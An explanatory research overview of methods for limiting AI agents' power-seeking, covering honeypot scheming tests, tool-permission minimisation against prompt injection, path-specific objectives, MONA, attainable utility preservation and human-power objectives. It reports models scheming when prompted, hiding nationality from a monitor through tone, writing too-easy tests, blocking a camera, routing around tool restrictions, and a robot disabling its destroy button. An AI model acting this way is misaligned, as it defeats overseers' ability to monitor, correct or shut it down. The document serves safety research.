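Tests in real workplaces can help rule out role-play. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini models coding tasks in the software that Google's alignment researchers use, with opportunities to pursue instrumental goals. The models did not scheme unprompted, but they sometimes did when the prompt encouraged them to be goal-directed or aware of their situation, or gave them a hidden goal. These prompted cases are weaker evidence of what the models would do without such prompts.

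A low rate of power-seeking can also reflect a lack of ability. In the experiment with administrator access, Grok 4 Fast showed none, but it also gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns and never completed more than 43 per cent of them. It might have had more opportunities to misbehave if it had persisted longer.

METR reached a similar view of Anthropic's models as a whole. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low, partly because they were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently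 ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. If they are right, the low rates in these experiments are a poor guide to how more capable models will behave with the same access.

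## Limiting what an agent can or wants to control

If today's agents rarely seek power partly because they lack the ability, designers need safeguards that will still work on more capable ones. They can remove some of the agent's available actions, change its objective so that it gains nothing from controlling certain variables, or tie its reward to how much power the agent or humans have.

### Removing tools and permissions

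Under least privilege, an old rule in computer security, a program should have only the authority its task requires. Developers often break this rule by giving language model agents every tool on the services the agents connect to. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the tools an agent can see as its standing authority, and argues that an agent should get high-risk tools only when its task requires them and it has authorisation.

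To apply the rule, a designer has to know which tools a task needs. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, found out by removing tools in a test environment that they could reset after each run. They define how necessary a tool $t$ is as

$$\mathcal{N}(t) = P(\text{success} \mid do(t \text{ available})) - P(\text{success} \mid do(t \text{ removed})),$$

with the same other tools available in both cases.

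How often agents use a tool is a poor guide to whether they need it. In one example, an assistant with 47 tools had to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. Removing the tool that reads cloud files cut its success rate from 93 to 5 per cent. The assistant had used the command line in 31 per cent of runs, but removing it made no measurable difference because the assistant could read copies of the logs instead.

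Testing every combination of 47 tools would take more than 100 trillion runs. Luo and colleagues instead trained a model on 512 runs per benchmark to predict which sets of tools would be enough. From those sets, they chose ones that limit what an attacker could do after hijacking the agent with instructions hidden in a web page or email.

| | Full access | Reduced access |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of tools | 45.7 | 9.9 |
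| Tasks completed | 79.4% | 78.2% |
| High-risk tools within an attacker's reach | 100% | 15.9% |
| Attacks that led to a high-risk action | 58.2% | 6.1% |

The fall in completed tasks is small enough to be due to chance. The results are averages over four older models, including GPT-4o, on simulated tasks, and a designer would have to repeat the experiment when the agent's work changed. In a few cases, extra tools lowered the success rate because the agent had more to choose from. Similarly, bandit agents learned faster when they considered only possibly-optimal minimal intervention sets.

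An agent can still do harm with the tools it keeps. Most of the attacks that still worked were on tasks for which the agent needed permission to change things. The flexibility that let the assistant manage without a command line can also help an agent get around a restriction. For example, an agent that can't delete a file may be able to overwrite it with a blank one. One tool can also reveal a password that unlocks another. When Luo and colleagues chose tool sets without modelling such chains of access, the agents completed about as many tasks, but the share of high-risk tools that an attacker could reach rose from 15.9 to 27.3 per cent.

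An appendix to *MONA* makes a similar point about limiting actions in general. Limiting actions works when designers know which ones are dangerous and there are few ways to bring about any given outcome, but a general-purpose agent can usually bring about the same outcome in many ways.

Designers can also restrict how an agent uses a tool. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists limits on when the agent may use the tool, on details such as the recipient or amount of a payment, on the data the tool returns, and on the authority the agent can pass to a sub-agent. Limits on data narrow the agent's policy scope without removing any action. The paper argues that tests should measure wrongly refused requests and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

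Training can make an agent use less of the authority it has. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 1,500 tasks with a penalty for unnecessary privileges. On new tasks, the share of runs it completed safely rose from 64.36 to 98.48 per cent in the training run they selected, and errors involving excess authority fell from 4.56 to 0.79 per cent. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports that labelling each tool with its privilege level also helps, especially alongside an instruction to use the least powerful tool. Both papers conclude that such methods should supplement external permission checks, not replace them. A secure check still works when an agent tries to exceed its authority, which training and labels can only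 make less likely.

### Ignoring gains made through certain variables

An agent has to be able to affect some variables to do its job. A recommender system, for instance, has to affect its users. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of an environment "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs may be an example. A path-specific objective gives the agent no credit for gains made through delicate variables.

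To calculate it, the designer picks a default action $\bar{a}$ and predicts how the delicate variables $Z$ would develop if the agent took it. The objective then scores every possible action $a$ as if $Z$ had developed in that way:

$$\mathcal{U}_{\text{path}}(a) = \mathcal{U}_{a,\,Z_{\bar{a}}}.$$

The agent's real action can still change $Z$, but the change doesn't affect its score. In the diagram of this objective, no path runs from the decision through $Z$ to utility, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on $Z$.

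In the earlier recommender example, the program showed political posts because agitated users click more on everything. If the objective evaluates posts as if users stayed calm, political and apolitical posts both score 0.5, and the program gains nothing by agitating users.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the path-specific objective on an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but someone is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in and earns 10. An agent with the path-specific objective scores the short path as if the person were still blocking it, so it takes the long path and earns 1. If the person is already in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. Because the objective gives the agent no reason to influence whether someone is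 in the river, the agent would also have no reason to rescue them.

In a simulated recommender system, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to training time. But preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw. The method therefore makes an agent safe only if the delicate variables are stable, meaning unlikely to be harmed by influence that isn't aimed at them. In the version of the recommender example where mood doesn't affect clicks, the path-specific objective still favours political posts, and users still end up agitated. Farquhar and colleagues describe proving stability as an open challenge.

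The designer must also predict what would have happened under the default action. When effects unfold over several steps, experiments alone can't determine the path-specific effect, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions. A simple approximation is to freeze the delicate variables at their current values, which works if they would have changed little anyway.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

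MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes incentives to control anything beyond the next step. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for rewards that arrive much later. MONA trains the agent only on the immediate reward $r^I$ and an approval score $r^A$, which is an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be later:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a}\left[\,r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\,\right].$$

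*MONA* includes a theorem that a MONA agent has an instrumental control incentive only on the state its action immediately produces, the reward for that step and the approval, whereas an ordinary agent has one on every later state and reward. Obtaining a password that will be useful ten steps later therefore benefits a MONA agent only if the overseer approves. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about whether an action is a good idea.

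The dam from the first section shows how a short-sighted agent can lose reward. Releasing the water today earns a reward of 1, and holding it until tomorrow is worth 2.7 after discounting. A short-sighted agent with no approval score releases it today. If the overseer knows that tomorrow will be hotter and gives holding the water an approval of 2.7, the agent holds it. If the overseer expects tomorrow to be like today, holding gets an approval of only 0.9, so the agent releases the water and gets 1.7 less than it could have. With perfect approval, MONA finds an optimal policy, but otherwise the agent can miss good plans that its overseer doesn't recognise.

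The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same feedback for both in the first two:

- **Programming.** Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests and then a program to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct tests that were too easy, so its reward was high but its programs did badly on a separate set of better tests. With MONA, it earned less reward and wrote better programs.
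- **Loan decisions.** The same model summarised an application without mentioning nationality, then made a decision from the summary. In the invented data, nationality matched the correct decision every time and cash flow matched it 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never penalised it. With MONA, changing the applicant's nationality didn't affect the model's performance.
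- **A camera in a grid.** An agent had to push one box into a hole, but could score twice if it first blocked a camera with another box. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the original data that the ordinary agent cheated 91.5 per cent of the time and did the task as intended 7.7 per cent of the time. For MONA, the figures were 0.0 and 99.9 per cent.

MONA's camera experiment used approval scores calculated from the intended behaviour. Heath replaced them with scores from a trained predictor. The best agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. This may be mostly because it trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment.

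The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. In a variation of the loan task, the researchers calculated approval by letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision and scoring the result. The model learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of its summary, and the cheating returned.

An overseer who can only predict will miss some excellent plans. *MONA* cites a famous move that top players at first took for a blunder, made by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Designers can recover some performance by letting the agent plan several steps ahead. In the camera grid, this helped when the approval scores were inaccurate, but it also made cheating more likely. MONA can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that just stores the expected answers to the tests. Each step must therefore be too small for the agent to do unacceptable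 harm within it. The researchers don't recommend the method for current systems, where they think monitoring is enough.

### Penalising changes in power

Path-specific objectives require a list of delicate variables. Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and co-authors introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), instead penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals. The designer chooses auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_N$ and a default action $a_0$, such as doing nothing. If $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most that the agent could earn from reward $R_i$ after taking action $a$, its new reward is

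$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,a_0)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,a_0)}.$$

The penalty covers gains as well as losses, so it discourages the agent from acquiring power as well as from breaking things.

In the earlier off-switch example, disabling the switch raised the agent's expected reward from 0.7 to 1. Suppose disabling it also raises the attainable value of every auxiliary goal by the same amount. The penalty is then $0.3\lambda/0.7$, so the agent leaves the switch alone if $\lambda$ is above 0.7. But it would then also refuse to install a harmless program that raised all these values from 0.7 to 0.8. No value of $\lambda$ makes the agent both accept the program and leave the switch alone, because the penalty measures how much an action changes the agent's power, not whether the change is dangerous.

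Turner reports that the method led agents to preserve options in small gridworlds, even when the auxiliary rewards were random. It later worked in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. It needed little extra computation there and didn't reduce performance on the intended task.

The original method is hard to apply to a language model because someone has to work out the best attainable result for each auxiliary goal. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, also point out that it provides no principled way to choose $\lambda$ and no guarantee about how often the agent does harm. They replace the attainable values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models, and penalise actions whose scores differ from those of a cautious default. They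 then adjust $\lambda$ after every step:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the harm observed at that step, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustments. If $\alpha$ is 5 per cent, one failure raises $\lambda$ by as much as 19 safe steps lower it. If the default action is safe enough, the average harm can't exceed $\alpha$ in the long run, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

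Overman and Bayati report that weaker overseers restrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent on programming tasks, and that the method substantially reduced ethical violations in text games while preserving reward. The violation rate was close to the target in both cases. But the method learns from failures, so it is better suited to frequent, recoverable mistakes than to a single disaster. It also limits power only if some of the overseers' scores reflect power.

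### Rewarding an agent for people's power

An agent could also have the goal of increasing people's power. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an agent that doesn't try to guess what people currently want. It considers many goals that each person might have and estimates the probability $V_h(s,g)$ that person $h$ could achieve goal $g$ from state $s$. The person's power, in bits, is

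$$W_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g V_h(s,g)^{\zeta}.$$

The experiment uses $\zeta = 2$, which favours reliable options. Someone who can reliably get either of two things has 1 bit of power, while someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different goals as the possible outcomes, has 0 bits, because $4 \times (1/2)^2 = 1$. The estimates allow for human error, so the agent doesn't gain by offering people more options than they can handle.

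The agent's reward at each moment combines everyone's power, and it tries to increase the discounted total over time. With the settings that Heitzig and Potham prefer, the momentary reward is

$$U(s) = -\Bigl(\sum_h 2^{-W_h(s)}\Bigr)^{\eta},$$

where $\eta$ is greater than 1. If two people have 1 bit each, the sum is $1/2 + 1/2 = 1$. If one of them loses that last choice, that person's term alone becomes 1, so no gain for the other can make up for it. This protects bystanders, whom an assistant that serves only its user can leave with less control. The agent chooses better actions more often but doesn't always choose the best one, which is meant to stop it from pushing a flawed measure to extremes.

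In a small gridworld, a locked door stood between a person and their goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing which square was the person's goal.

Heitzig and Potham also describe how such a robot could end up with more power than the person it serves. The robot opens a series of boxes, each containing switches that control different parts of the world. Fewer than half the switches in each box have labels that a person can read. The robot hands those over because that increases the person's power. It keeps the rest because handing over switches the person can't use would delay opening the next box. If each box has ten switches and four have readable labels, after five boxes the person has 20 switches and the robot has 30.

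The robot has no use at first for the switches it kept, but it will flip them if the next box opens only after it has done so. If some switches could destroy the world, the robot might flip one of those too, because it sometimes chooses a worse action. Attainable utility preservation would penalise the robot for gaining so many switches if its auxiliary goals depended on them. Heitzig and Potham's objective doesn't count the robot's power.

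The objective can also give the robot a reason to resist being switched off. In another example, the robot can disable a pause button and a button that destroys it. It usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because a destroyed robot can't help anyone. If the person would have almost no power without the robot, it disables both.

Heitzig and Potham have tested their approach only in the gridworld, and they call for independent attempts to find flaws in it. The agent also needs a good model of the world and of how people make decisions, as well as a suitable set of possible goals. With the wrong set, a robot could give people a great deal of control over things they don't care about, as in the earlier example of the board of useless switches.

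### What the designer must know in advance

The table compares what each method requires the designer to know and what can go wrong even if the method works as designed.

| Method | What the designer must know | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Removing tools or permissions | Which actions, alone or in combination, are harmful | The agent reaches the same result another way |
| Path-specific objectives | Which variables are delicate, how they affect reward and how they would develop by default | Delicate variables suffer side effects |
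| MONA | How useful each step is likely to be, and how small a step must be | The agent does harm within one step or misleads the overseer |
| Attainable utility preservation | A safe default action, suitable auxiliary goals and the size of the penalty | The agent refuses useful actions |
| Maximising human power | People's possible goals and how they make decisions | The agent gains power that people can't use |

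Suppose, as in an earlier example, that designers give an agent access to its computer's settings without noticing that they include the off-switch. Restricting permissions won't help, because nobody knows there is anything to restrict. A path-specific objective fails for the same reason if the designers haven't listed the switch as a delicate variable. MONA doesn't require the designers to know about the switch, but the agent might still disable it if the overseer mistakes this for a routine change of settings. Attainable utility preservation can discourage the agent from disabling the switch even if nobody has thought of it, because being switched off affects almost every auxiliary goal. However, this method requires estimates of what the agent could achieve, and nobody can calculate these exactly for an agent on the open internet.

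The evidence is strongest for permission limits, which researchers have tested on language models with dozens of tools. Most tests of the other methods used gridworlds, games or tasks with only two steps. Permission limits also don't depend on what the agent learns to want. The other methods mostly work by changing what training rewards, and a trained network doesn't necessarily adopt its reward as a goal. *MONA* acknowledges that although its method removes the incentive that training gives an agent to cheat over several steps, an agent that has acquired other goals might cheat anyway.
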